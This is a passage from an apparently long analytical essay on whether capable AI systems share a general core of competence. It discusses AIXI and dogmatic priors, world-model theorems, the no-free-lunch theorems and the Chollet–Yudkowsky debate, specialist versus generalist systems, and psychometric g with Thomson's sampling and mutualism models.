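A more modest reply is that an ideal can be useful even if nothing reaches it. No real engine is as efficient as the ideal heat engine of thermodynamics, but engineers still measure real engines against it. Rathmanner and Hutter similarly treat Solomonoff induction as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate. So I don't think uncomputability shows that competent systems have nothing in common, but they might still approximate the ideal in different ways.

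*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds that some agents do better than AIXI on Earth because they start with knowledge of Earth. For example, an ordinary self-driving system would drive more safely than AIXI, though it would do worse in environments unrelated to driving. Letting AIXI watch traffic for a few years first would make the comparison fairer, but much of its driving skill would then come from what it had learned about roads.

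### Dependence on the reference machine

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an introduction to the theory, says that AIXI has no adjustable parameters. But somebody has to choose the reference machine. A program that is short in one programming language can be long in another, so the choice determines which theories count as simple.

The choice of machine matters for prediction only up to a point. Any universal computer can imitate any other if one puts a translator in front of the program, so changing machines changes K by no more than the length of the translator. That constant makes little difference over an infinite sequence, but it can make the error bound useless over a finite life. Suppose the true process has a K of 1,000 on one machine, and a second machine needs a 10,000-bit translator to imitate the first. K on the second machine could then be as high as 11,000, which would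 put the bound on total squared error at 3,812. If an agent makes only 3,000 predictions in its life, its total squared error can't exceed 3,000 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Planning is much more sensitive to the choice of machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no similar constant limits the damage when AIXI chooses actions. The machine determines the prior, which is the set of initial weights. In the button example, suppose that a third program is only 16 bits long on another machine. In this program the left button also pays 0.4, but a single press of the right button ends all rewards forever. This program gets about 93 percent of the weight. With ten presses remaining, trying the right button has an expected total reward of about 0.35, compared with 4 for pressing left every time, so AIXI presses left. All three programs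 correctly predict the result of each press, so the weights never change and AIXI never learns whether the right button is dangerous. It would try the right button only if the left one paid less than about 0.015 per press.

Leike and Hutter show that for any policy a computer can follow, some reference machine gives AIXI a "dogmatic prior", which makes it stick to that policy as long as the policy's expected reward doesn't fall close to zero. With one of these machines, AIXI scores close to the minimum on Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure. Changing the reference machine used in the measure itself can make "do nothing" score close to the maximum.

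Another of their machines makes AIXI indifferent between all its options during a finite life. Every program on that machine begins with a string of bits that scrambles AIXI's actions before they reach the environment. All possible scramblings have equal weight, so every action has the same expected result. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another prior that stops AIXItl from acting at all.

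These machines are unnatural, as Leike and Hutter agree, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring short translators to and from an accepted machine doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to choose the accepted machine. According to Leike and Hutter, Markus Müller tried to find natural machines by asking how easily universal machines can simulate one another, but the probabilities he was looking for do not exist.

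Adding exploration works better. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a theory at random in proportion to its weight and acts for a while as if it were true. Such an agent would eventually press the right button. But the dogma might be true, and Leike and Hutter point out that an agent that explores enough to escape every bad prior has to take actions it believes are very likely to be harmful or dangerous.

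The dogmatic agent is a problem for premise 1 of the asymmetry argument, because observations can correct a false belief only if they test it. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but two agents with different priors can disagree forever about what a button does if neither presses it. The premise is most plausible for systems that mostly predict, such as a language model in its initial training on text, because the data test their predictions whatever they do.

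A bigger problem with Premise 2, read as a claim about shared method, is that "every competent system approximates AIXI" rules nothing out unless we specify which priors are allowed. Leike and Hutter show that if an agent's lifetime is finite, then for any policy there is a prior under which AIXI would follow it. So one can describe any behaviour, competent or not, as perfect planning with unusual beliefs. A prior can also contain as much detail about particular domains as any patchwork.

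### Must a competent agent have a model of its world?

AIXI shows that accurate beliefs and planning would be enough for broad competence, given unlimited computing power. Newer theorems concern whether competence requires a model of the world. An older result, the good regulator theorem of 1970, proves much less than people have often claimed, which is that every good controller must contain a model of what it controls. Even a controller that does the same thing in every situation can satisfy the theorem.

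*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision and then receives a score. The environment is a network of causes and effects, and the agent's decision affects the score without altering the network. Someone intervenes on the network, for instance by fixing one of the variables, and tells the agent what they did. The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on the environment, and that the agent still decides nearly as well as possible, without retraining, after any such intervention on any variable or any random mixture of interventions. In almost all such environments, one can then use the agent's decisions alone to reconstruct the causal network for all the variables that affect the score. The reconstruction is exact if the agent is optimal. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the error grows in proportion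 to the shortfall.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a commuter scores 1 for carrying an umbrella in the rain or leaving it at home on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. An optimal commuter takes the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 50 percent. Now we tell the commuter that a machine will keep the sky dry with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is p, the chance is now (1 − q)p. We raise q until the commuter starts leaving the umbrella at home. If that happens at q = 0.375, then 0.625p = 0.5, so p = 0.8. We can then repeat the procedure while forcing the barometer to read "low". The commuter still switches at q = 0.375, so the barometer reading has no effect on the chance of rain.

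This shows that any two agents that satisfy the assumptions in the same environment must encode the same causal facts, but it doesn't show that they share a planner. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that someone with the causal model can work out good decisions for any other score that depends on the same variables, which supports the idea that the goal is a free parameter. But their main assumption is very demanding. An agent that copes with every such intervention already generalizes extremely well, and premise 3 is about whether training produces such agents. Richens and Everitt note that an agent can't learn the model if its training data don't contain enough information to determine it.

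Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that act over many steps and change their environment as they go. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in and can get from any state to any other, and the rules never change. The agent's choices involve no randomness. Its goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The theorem assumes that, for every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. One can then estimate the probability P that an action taken in one state leads to another state, with an error of at most

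$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this error bound is about 0.075. With the same P and n, an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) still determines P to within about 0.22. The estimate improves as n grows.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot faces a door that sticks. We ask it either to turn left and then open the door on at most r of its next 100 attempts, or to turn right and then open it on more than r of them. Its first move commits it to one option. The second option is the better bet when r is small, and the first is better when r is large. If the robot switches from right to left when r is around 70, the door must open about 70 percent of the time. We learn this from the robot's choices, even if nothing inside it represents the number 70.

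The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely, and Richens and colleagues prove that its policy may reveal nothing about the probabilities. For longer goals, the result seems fairly robust. In experiments with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, all their agents violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

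Other researchers have since weakened the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything, and shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average. It also proves that any two near-optimal agents that keep no unnecessary information must make the same distinctions wherever these matter for their decisions, though they may encode them differently. Of these results, this one comes closest to showing that the agents share an internal model.

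But Nayebi also shows that tests which fall into separate blocks favour agents that store the information for each block separately, so an agent's knowledge may be a patchwork if its tasks are. No theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make a distinction that its tasks never test.

These theorems also don't show that the agent uses a model to plan. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use "world model" for many different things, and that even a policy for choosing actions can be seen as implicitly containing a model. A version of Block's conversation machine could store the best action for every goal and every history within some limit. It would satisfy the theorem up to that limit, and we could work out from its entries how often the door sticks. But the machine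 couldn't use that fact for a goal missing from its table. Richens and colleagues suggest that a few simple tasks might teach an agent enough about the world to generalize, in principle, to any task. That would strongly support premise 3, but the agent would need a way to extract that knowledge and apply it.

### Many mechanisms can approximate one ideal

A lookup table can even score arbitrarily close to AIXI on the official measure of intelligence. Leike and Hutter prove this for agents that care less about rewards the further off they are. Suppose each reward counts half as much as the one before. The first ten steps then account for all but about a thousandth of the total, so a table that lists what AIXI would do in those steps scores within 0.001 of AIXI, even if it acts arbitrarily and has no competence after that. With four possible inputs at each step, the table needs only 349,525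 entries. No general procedure can fill it in, but a finite table with the right entries exists.

Realistic approximations differ too. Rathmanner and Hutter discuss the minimum description length principle and context tree weighting, among others. The first picks the single theory that gives the shortest total description of the theory plus the data. The second averages over many predictors, each of which uses only a limited number of recent digits. Both put Solomonoff's preference for simplicity into practice, and a system could do well in training with either.

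This is why premise 3 doesn't follow from the existence of an ideal. How a system behaves in new situations depends on where its approximation fails, and the ideal doesn't determine that. Suppose every fifth digit of a sequence is a 1 and the rest are 0s. Both methods soon predict it perfectly. If instead every twentieth digit is a 1, the first method can still find the rule. But a context tree that uses only the last ten digits can't tell how long ago the last 1 appeared once ten 0s have passed, so after ten 0s in a row it gives the next digit a 10 percent chance of being a 1. Tests that used only cycles of ten digits or fewer would not have revealed this difference.

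## What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

Solomonoff's method works because it gives short programs more weight than long ones. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and other researchers proved that every successful method needs some bias of this kind. If all possible problems count equally, every way of learning or searching performs the same on average as random guessing. These results are called the no-free-lunch theorems because, as the educational website AISafety.info explains, a method that does better than average on some problems must do worse on others. Critics of general intelligence have cited the theorems as proof that it can't exist. If they are right, premise 2 is false whatever we find inside brains or neural networks.

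### Learning from examples

The first theorems concern supervised learning, in which a learner sees some inputs with their correct labels and then has to label the rest. Schaffer published a version in 1994 and Wolpert published another in 1996. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam’s Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a simple form of the theorem with four assumptions:

1. There are finitely many inputs and finitely many labels.
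2. Every possible way of assigning labels to inputs is equally likely.
3. Only inputs outside the training set count towards the score.
4. All mistakes are equally bad.

Every learner then has an expected error rate of (L − 1)/L on the new inputs, where L is the number of labels. That is 50 percent with two labels and 90 percent with ten. This is because, whatever data the learner has seen, the assignments that fit the data divide evenly among the possible labels of any new input, so each label is equally likely.

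For example, suppose a botanist wants to label three berries 0 for safe or 1 for poisonous. There are eight possible labelings: 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. The botanist learns that the first two berries are safe, which leaves 000 and 001. If all eight labelings were equally likely at the start, the third berry is equally likely to be safe or poisonous. Looking for a pattern doesn't help, because the rule "the third berry is like the second" is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and the opposite rule is right for the other four.

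Now suppose the berries grow on related plants, so the botanist starts with a weight of 0.20 on 000 and 0.05 on 001. The same two observations eliminate the other six labelings, which had a total weight of 0.75, so the chance that the third berry is safe is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05), or 80 percent. The prediction depends on the starting weights, since the same observations supported no prediction under the earlier weights.

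The third assumption excludes mere memory. A botanist who remembers the first two berries will label them correctly under any weighting, but that isn't generalization. Some versions of the theorem do without this assumption. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) describes one by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David that counts errors on all inputs and needs no weights. For every learner, there is some task that it will probably do badly and that another learner would do perfectly. So no learner is good at everything, but the task it fails at might be one that nobody will ever face.

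### Searching for the best option

Wolpert and Macready published the theorem for search in 1997. It covers methods that look for the best point in a space by testing one point at a time. In the set-up Igel and Toussaint describe in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, a method learns the value of a point only by testing it, never tests the same point twice, and is scored only on the sequence of values it finds. Averaged over all possible functions from points to values, every such method has the same score. Wolpert points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that a method that always moves downhill is therefore no better at finding low points, on average, than one that always moves uphill.

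The theorem can hold even if the weights are very unequal. Suppose exactly one of three boxes contains a coin. Five of the eight ways to put coins in the boxes then have zero weight. But if the coin is equally likely to be in each box, finding it takes two tries on average, whatever order the boxes are opened in. If the first box has the coin half the time and the others a quarter of the time each, opening the first box first takes 1.75 tries on average, and opening it last takes 2.25.

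Igel and Toussaint prove that all search methods perform equally well on average if and only if rearranging a function's values never makes it more or less likely. They argue that real problems rarely meet this condition. On a map of gentle hills, for example, neighbouring points never differ much in height. Shuffling the heights at random almost always creates cliffs, so the shuffled maps can't be as likely as the original. One search method can then do better than another, but we can't tell which without knowing which functions are more likely.

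### From the theorems to a case against general intelligence

François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, used the theorems in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* to argue against the possibility of the rapid AI self-improvement that Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated. In passages Yudkowsky quotes in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Chollet wrote that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", because no algorithm beats chance across all possible problems. He concluded that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem.

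Chollet also argued on empirical grounds that all the intelligent systems we know are highly specialized. Go programs specialize in Go, octopuses in being octopuses and humans in being human. He doubted that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, because the brain comes with built-in expectations of grasping hands and a sucking mouth.

Goldfeder and colleagues used the theorems more narrowly in 2026, to reject as infeasible any definition of artificial general intelligence that covers everything computable. They also object to definitions based on human abilities, but on the separate ground that calling those abilities general is inconsistent.

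The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a method that works well on nearly every problem in our world only if our world's problems resemble a random sample of all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson found Chollet's use of the theorem profoundly annoying. He called the theorem a trivial statement about random instances, for which nothing beats brute-force search.

### A world with patterns in it

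Yudkowsky answered Chollet with Laplace's rule of succession, which can be used to predict coin flips. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next flip at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After a thousand heads in a row, that is 99.9 percent. A learner that gives equal weight to every possible sequence of flips would still assign heads a probability of 50 percent.

Laplace's rule does only slightly worse than the 50 percent learner when there is no pattern to find. Suppose we score each prediction by the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. Over 1,000 flips, Laplace's rule wins by about 154 bits if 730 are heads and loses by less than 5 bits if 500 are. If all sequences are equally likely, nearly all of them resemble the second case, and the small losses outweigh the rare large gains. (The two learners would tie on the number of wrong guesses,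 which is the measure used in the theorems above.) Laplace's rule does much better in a world that often produces biased coins.

The example suggests a meaning of "general" that is compatible with the theorems. A rule that always predicts 73 percent is ideal for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule is almost as good for that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it also works for coins with other biases. A person can also learn a repeating sequence such as heads, tails, tails, while Laplace's rule learns only that about a third of the flips are heads. Solomonoff's method would find any pattern that a short enough program can generate. Each of these does well in a wider range of orderly environments than the one before. In its reply, MIRI treats this as greater generality. In this sense, humans are more general than octopuses. People have walked on the Moon, where no human ancestor lived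 but past experience is still a guide to the future.

Yudkowsky applies the same rule to the thought experiment about the octopus's body. The part of the human brain that controls movement might be like the rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance, in which case it could never adapt. Or it might be like Laplace's rule with 72 imaginary heads and 26 imaginary tails already counted. That learner also starts at 73 percent, but if only 7 percent of flips are heads, its estimate will drop to about 13 percent after a thousand flips and 8 percent after ten thousand. Whether built-in expectations make a learner narrow therefore depends on whether enough evidence can overturn them, and the theorems don't settle that for any particular brain. Yudkowsky also expects that people who had to steer an octopus-like robot from a console would learn by ordinary deliberate practice, as they learn to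 fly aeroplanes.

Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, also by Yudkowsky, adds that the argument against general intelligence proves too much. Human brains are physical systems and they work, so no correct theorem can forbid a machine to work at least as well. This doesn't refute Chollet's view that humans are specialists too, but a machine could be exactly as specialized as we are and still do physics, law and engineering, which is broad enough to matter to the asymmetry argument. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* points out that the theorem even permits a worldwide research organization whose members think a thousand times faster than people and can copy themselves at will.

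A learner can fail even in an orderly world. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can build a binary sequence by always choosing the digit the predictor rates less likely, as a commenter under the same explainer suggested. The predictor will get every digit wrong, even though the rule that generates the sequence is barely longer to state than the predictor itself. In practice, this would require something that can simulate the learner and is trying to make it fail, as a rival might but planets and proteins don't. A system that generalizes well about nature could therefore do much worse against opponents that understand it.

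### What a preference for simplicity achieves

Knowing that the world is orderly isn't enough to work out how much a learner gains from expecting order. Lattimore and Hutter replaced the equal weights of the theorem with Solomonoff's, which give more weight to labelings that a short program can produce. They proved that some learner then has an expected error below 50 percent when the set of inputs is large and the training data include all but a fixed number of them. They call this result "extremely weak". The proof relies on a single labeling, in which every input is labeled 1. The weight of this labeling doesn't shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows, so a learner that has seen only 1s gains by guessing 1 again.

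A learner that picks the simplest labeling that fits the training data does much better. Suppose the rule that determines the labels takes 1,000 bits to describe, the inputs are a simple list of a million items, and the learner sees the labels of a random tenth of them. The learner then mislabels at most roughly 2 percent of the rest. Like Solomonoff's method, this learner is uncomputable, but it shows that one bias can be enough for every kind of structured problem.

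However, the guarantee depends on the random choice of training data. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of the sixteen strings from 0000 to 1111, where the correct label is just the first digit. If the learner sees only the first eight strings, from 0000 to 0111, every label it sees is 0. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for all eight remaining strings. If coin tosses decide which labels it sees, it will very likely find the right rule. (With so few strings the choice of reference machine can matter, but Lattimore and Hutter say that this problem disappears with more than a thousand.)

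This is a serious problem for premise 3. The learner in the example has an excellent bias and the true rule is extremely simple, yet the learner fails completely on inputs that differ from its training data in one consistent way. Yudkowsky and Soares are interested in leaps such as the one from hunting to rocketry, where the new situations are rarely like random samples from the training situations. A preference for simplicity helps with such leaps only if the training data are varied enough to rule out the simple rules that would fail later.

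Goldblum and colleagues asked whether real data and real neural networks share a preference for simplicity. They began with a no-free-lunch theorem of their own, Theorem 3.1. Suppose n inputs have random labels from C classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p satisfies

$$\mathrm{CE}(p)\;\ge\;\ln C-\frac{\ln 2}{n}\left(K(p)+2\log_2 K(p)+\log\frac{1}{\delta}+c\right)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. Lower is better, and random guessing among C classes scores ln C. K(p) is the classifier's Kolmogorov complexity, and c is a small constant. With two classes and a million inputs, a classifier with a complexity of 100,000 bits scores at least about 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing. With a billion inputs, the same classifier can't do noticeably better than guessing.

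The proof treats prediction as compression. Anyone with a good classifier can save space by storing the classifier and a short record of its mistakes instead of the labels. Random labels, like a record of coin tosses, almost never compress, so a classifier can fit them only if it is about as long as the list of labels. The original theorem weights all problems equally, so almost all of the weight goes to problems like this, which contain nothing to learn.

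Real datasets are very different. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of many image collections and tables, which they could not have done if the labels were random. They also tested small convolutional networks, which are neural networks designed for images and exploit the fact that nearby pixels are usually related. They gave these networks tables of data about things like ad clicks and flight delays, turning each column into a pixel. Neighbouring pixels had no special relationship, but the networks still learned to classify new rows well. A bound based on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their performance, so a general preference for simple rules seems to matter more here than anything specific to vision.

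They found the same preference in language models. They generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random settings produced repetitive sequences such as 0101010101 far more often than irregular ones.

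This is good evidence for a shared method of learning, at least among neural networks. It is much weaker evidence for shared performance, because the researchers trained a network on each table separately, so a network trained on flight delays didn't need any information about advertisements. Networks also aren't biased toward simplicity in exactly Solomonoff's sense. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation for each input and so can't run many short algorithms that would generalize well. On problems with a recursive structure, transformers may learn shortcuts that fail on new cases.

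### Wolpert's own reading

Wolpert doesn't believe that all problems are equally likely, and says the theorems don't recommend that assumption. For him it is a tool for comparing methods. If P(f) is the probability of facing problem f, and S(A, f) is how well method A does on f, then A's expected score is

$$\sum_f P(f)\,S(A,f)$$

P contains all the facts about the world, and S contains all the facts about the method. A method does well to the extent that its strengths match the problems the world presents, so a claim that a method is good is incomplete without some account of P. Wolpert sees no conflict between his theorem and Lattimore and Hutter's result, since they assume a particular P. But he denies that "real problems aren't all equally likely" is enough to justify any particular method, because a method that does better than another for some choices of P does correspondingly worse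 for others.

Wolpert's most surprising example concerns cross-validation, the usual way to choose among learning methods. A scientist hides part of the data, trains each method on the rest and keeps the one that predicts the hidden part best. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the worst one instead. Both procedures are themselves learning methods, so if all labelings are equally likely, they do equally well on new inputs. Everyone would still choose cross-validation, but according to Wolpert nobody has formally stated the assumption about the world that justifies this choice.

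Goldblum and colleagues calculate that, with more than 99 percent probability, someone who uses 20,000 hidden examples to choose the best of 100 million models will overestimate its accuracy by at most a few percentage points. The calculation holds for any true labeling, as long as the examples are a random sample. Wolpert objects that results of this kind fix the labeling and average over the data, while a scientist has the data and is uncertain about the labeling.

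A numerical example helps reconcile the two views. Suppose a classifier labels 20 out of 20 hidden berries correctly. If the labels are coin tosses, the chance of this is about one in a million, and a calculation like Goldblum's shows only that such flukes are rare. A botanist who is certain that all labelings are equally likely must conclude that this was a fluke and that the classifier has a 50 percent chance of getting the next berry right. But if the botanist began by giving even a 1 percent chance that the classifier is 95 percent accurate on berries in general, that explanation is now nearly 3,800 times as likely as luck.

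So only someone with no doubts at all could still give equal weight to all labelings after a few successful predictions. Wolpert could fairly reply that "accurate on berries in general" already assumes a link between the berries we have seen and the ones we haven't. But every science makes that assumption, and Wolpert says nobody disputes it, so someone who believes in a core of competence can safely make it too.

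### Specialists and generalists

Goldfeder and colleagues also claim that a system devoted to one task will usually beat a system with equal resources that has to cover many. They cite the no-free-lunch theorems for this, but it is a separate claim. The theorems apply even to learners with unlimited computing power, and if all problems are equally likely, specializing in one kind of problem gives a learner no advantage on new inputs. The case for specialists rests on limited resources, which are a constraint even in a world where some problems are more likely than others.

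What someone learns for one task can help with infinitely many others. Children who learn to carry, for example, can do any addition problem without studying each one. The simplest argument against general competence is that a finite amount of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each, but this assumes that nothing learned for one task helps with another.

As in Armstrong's toy model, the result depends on how much one ability helps or hinders another. Suppose each of ten tasks requires 100 units of learning that is useful for all ten and 10 units that are useful for that task alone. Ten separate specialists need 1,100 units in total, and one generalist needs 200. With 10 shared units and 100 separate ones per task, the specialists still need 1,100 but the generalist needs 1,010, and even a little interference between tasks could cancel that advantage. In the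 first case, the generalist beats a team of specialists that has the same total number of units. However, a single specialist with 200 units could beat the generalist at one task, because it has 90 units left after learning the basics. "Equal resources" can mean either comparison, and Goldfeder and colleagues mostly mean the second.

Goldfeder and colleagues have some evidence that tasks interfere with one another. When a network learns several tasks at once, adjustments that improve one can damage another, an effect called negative transfer. Some large models send each query to a specialized subset of their parameters, which Goldfeder and colleagues take as an admission that specialization works better. They also point to AlphaFold, which greatly improved predictions of protein shapes with a design and training specific to that problem. They doubt that an AI that also had to fold laundry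 could match it, unless it developed a specialized part for proteins. They accept, though, that learning one task can help with another when the two share a common structure.

They also argue that planning in arbitrary environments is intractable in the worst case, while a specialist can restrict itself to easier cases. Arbital points out that, similarly, finding the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary protein is extremely hard in theory, but organisms mostly use proteins that fold reliably. Worst cases limit a generalist only if its environment contains many of them, and AlphaFold's success suggests that problems that are hard in theory can be manageable in practice.

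The history of machine learning looks at first like strong evidence against specialists. Goldblum and colleagues describe how researchers once used a different hand-designed method for each kind of data, such as one for finding topics in documents and another for describing shapes in images. Neural networks designed for images or for sequences replaced these methods, and transformers have since taken over many of the tasks of both kinds of network. Go followed a similar course. MIRI relates that AlphaGo learned from a large collection of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero, which had a simpler design and started from scratch, taught itself in three days to play far better than any human.

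But AlphaGo Zero played only Go, so its success shows that a general learning method can replace human knowledge of a domain without showing that one trained system can replace many. The same is true of a transformer trained only on proteins. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that methods that make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on expert knowledge, and they expect future builders of protein-folding systems to need less and less knowledge of proteins. But they maintain that the system itself should still concentrate on proteins.

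Goldblum and colleagues also report an experiment that comes closer to testing a generalist. They combined a small image network that does well on small datasets with a larger one that does well on large datasets, and added a penalty that favoured the small network. The combination did well on both kinds of dataset, but it needed both networks and so had more resources than either one alone. Neither this experiment nor AlphaFold compares a specialist with a generalist given equal resources. The replacement of old methods by new ones doesn't either, because computing power and data grew enormously in the meantime. The claim about specialists may well be true for a single task with fixed resources. Premise 3 could still be true in that case, since it requires a system to do well in new domains but not to beat every specialist there.

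### What a core would have to be

The theorems mainly concern shared method, one of the four meanings of a common core. They rule out a method of prediction or search that works well whatever the world is like. Any core of competence must therefore include an inductive bias that suits this world, such as a preference for simple rules. The theorems don't rule out a single bias that works for physics, medicine and persuasion.

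The theorems don't rule out a shared target, because accurate beliefs about this world agree no matter how badly the same learner would do in others. They also don't address shared mechanism, because the proofs treat a learner only as a rule that turns data into guesses. Two learners that make the same guesses count as the same, even if they work in completely different ways. For shared performance, the theorems rule out any guarantee of success in new domains without assumptions about how those domains resemble the old ones. The example of the sixteen strings shows how easily such an assumption can fail even when the world is simple.

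The need for a bias doesn't distinguish competence from values either, since a similar theorem applies to inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. The asymmetry argument also requires the claim that the biases of trained systems are better suited to learning facts than values.

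## General ability and specialized expertise in humans

The human brain has an inductive bias that works for physics, medicine and persuasion, so people are the best evidence that one kind of system can become competent at all three. Psychologists have studied human abilities for more than a century, and two of their main findings seem hard to reconcile. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, but practising one kind of task rarely makes anyone better at a very different kind.

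### The general factor

If a thousand adults take tests of vocabulary, mental arithmetic, memory for digits and pattern completion, scores on every pair of tests will correlate positively, even though the tests seem to have little in common. (A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no such relationship.) *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* lists this pattern, called the positive manifold, among the most replicated findings in psychology. Charles Spearman, who first described it, thought that every test draws on a single underlying ability, which he called *g*.

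A general factor is a single statistical variable that accounts for much of the correlation among scores on different tests. In the simplest model, each test has a loading λ, which is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings:

$$r_{ij}=\lambda_i\lambda_j$$

If vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, patterns 0.7 and digits 0.6, the three correlations between them are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. Squaring a loading gives the share of the differences in that test's scores (the variance) that the factor accounts for, which here is 64, 49 and 36 percent. On real intelligence tests the share is typically 40 to 60 percent, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, and *g* also predicts school achievement, income and how long people live.

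Researchers agree that *g* is a useful summary, but not on what causes it. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) write that a century of research has produced no agreement about what *g* is. Candidates include brain size, processing speed and working memory, which is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. They distinguish between a factor that causes the measurements it summarizes and one that only summarizes them. Spearman thought *g* was a cause, like the temperature that makes a set of imprecise thermometers roughly agree. An economic index is only a summary of numbers that tend to move together, and a rise in the index doesn't make any company prosper.

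Even if he was right, *g* is weak evidence for a core, because it describes differences between people, while a core would be something people share. If everyone had the same general problem-solver, it would contribute nothing to the correlations, since scores can correlate only if people differ. So humans could have a core without a general factor. One of Spearman's contemporaries showed that a general factor could also arise without a core.

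### Correlations without a common cause

Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that a mental test samples from many small, independent elements, which he called bonds. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains that in his model every bond is equally likely to be part of any given test, and that he saw no need for *g*.

Suppose there are 1,000 elements, and each person has some of them and lacks the others, independently and at random. Test A draws on 400 elements chosen at random, and a person's score is the number of those 400 that they have. Test B draws on another random 400. Each element in test A has a 40 percent chance of being in test B as well, so the two tests share about 160. Only the shared elements make the scores rise and fall together. If each element contributes a variance of *v*, the covariance of the two scores is 160*v* and the variance of each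 score is 400*v*, so the correlation is

$$r=\frac{160v}{\sqrt{400v\times 400v}}=0.40$$

Every other test that draws on a random 400 elements will also correlate with these two at about 0.40. A psychologist who analysed the scores would find one general factor, with a loading of about 0.63 on each test. It would account for 40 percent of the variance, which is within the range for real tests. But the factor reflects only how many of the 1,000 elements a person has, because the model includes no general ability. In a set of ten such tests, the expected number of elements that all ten share is 1,000 × 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.1, so there is probably none.

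Thomson's model also implies that broad tests should have higher loadings than narrow ones. A test that draws on 900 elements would have a loading of about 0.95, and one that draws on 100 about 0.32. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two prominent defenders of *g*, objected that some very narrow tests have high loadings too. They also pointed out that repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, though the two tasks must overlap heavily. Their other objection was that brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability and spares the rest. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that all these observations are robust. They think sampling must be at least partly right, because it is probably impossible to design a test that measures only one thing.

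Their own explanation, the *mutualism* model of 2006, starts with abilities that have nothing in common. Vocabulary helps a child to reason, and reasoning helps the child to work out what new words mean. They borrowed the mathematics from ecology, where it describes species that help each other to grow. If $x_i$ is a person's current level of ability $i$, then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right)+a_i\sum_{j\neq i}M_{ij}\frac{x_j x_i}{K_i}$$

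The first term describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at a limit $K_i$, which depends on the person's genes and environment. The constant $a_i$ sets the speed. The second term adds the help from other abilities, and $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps ability $i$. Growth stops when

$$x_i=K_i+\sum_{j\neq i}M_{ij}x_j$$

Suppose there are only two abilities, vocabulary and reasoning, and each ends up at the limit it would reach alone plus 0.2 times the final level of the other. A child with a limit of 10 for both reaches 12.5 in both. If the child's reasoning limit is 20 instead, the child reaches about 22.9 in reasoning and 14.6 in vocabulary. If the two limits are unrelated but vary equally across a population, the final abilities correlate at about 0.38. With ten abilities that all help one another, a multiplier of just 0.07 produces correlations of about 0.42.

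Critics of mutualism have mostly attacked its account of development. Gilles Gignac argued that *g* is stable from the age of three, whereas under mutualism the correlations should start low and grow as the abilities strengthen each other. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise was mistaken. Richard Nisbett and colleagues objected that the model doesn't separate genetic from environmental effects. Van der Maas and colleagues replied that $K_i$ includes both, but accepted that the original model left out the way abilities change a person's surroundings. For example, a child who is good at basketball gets better coaching and improves further.

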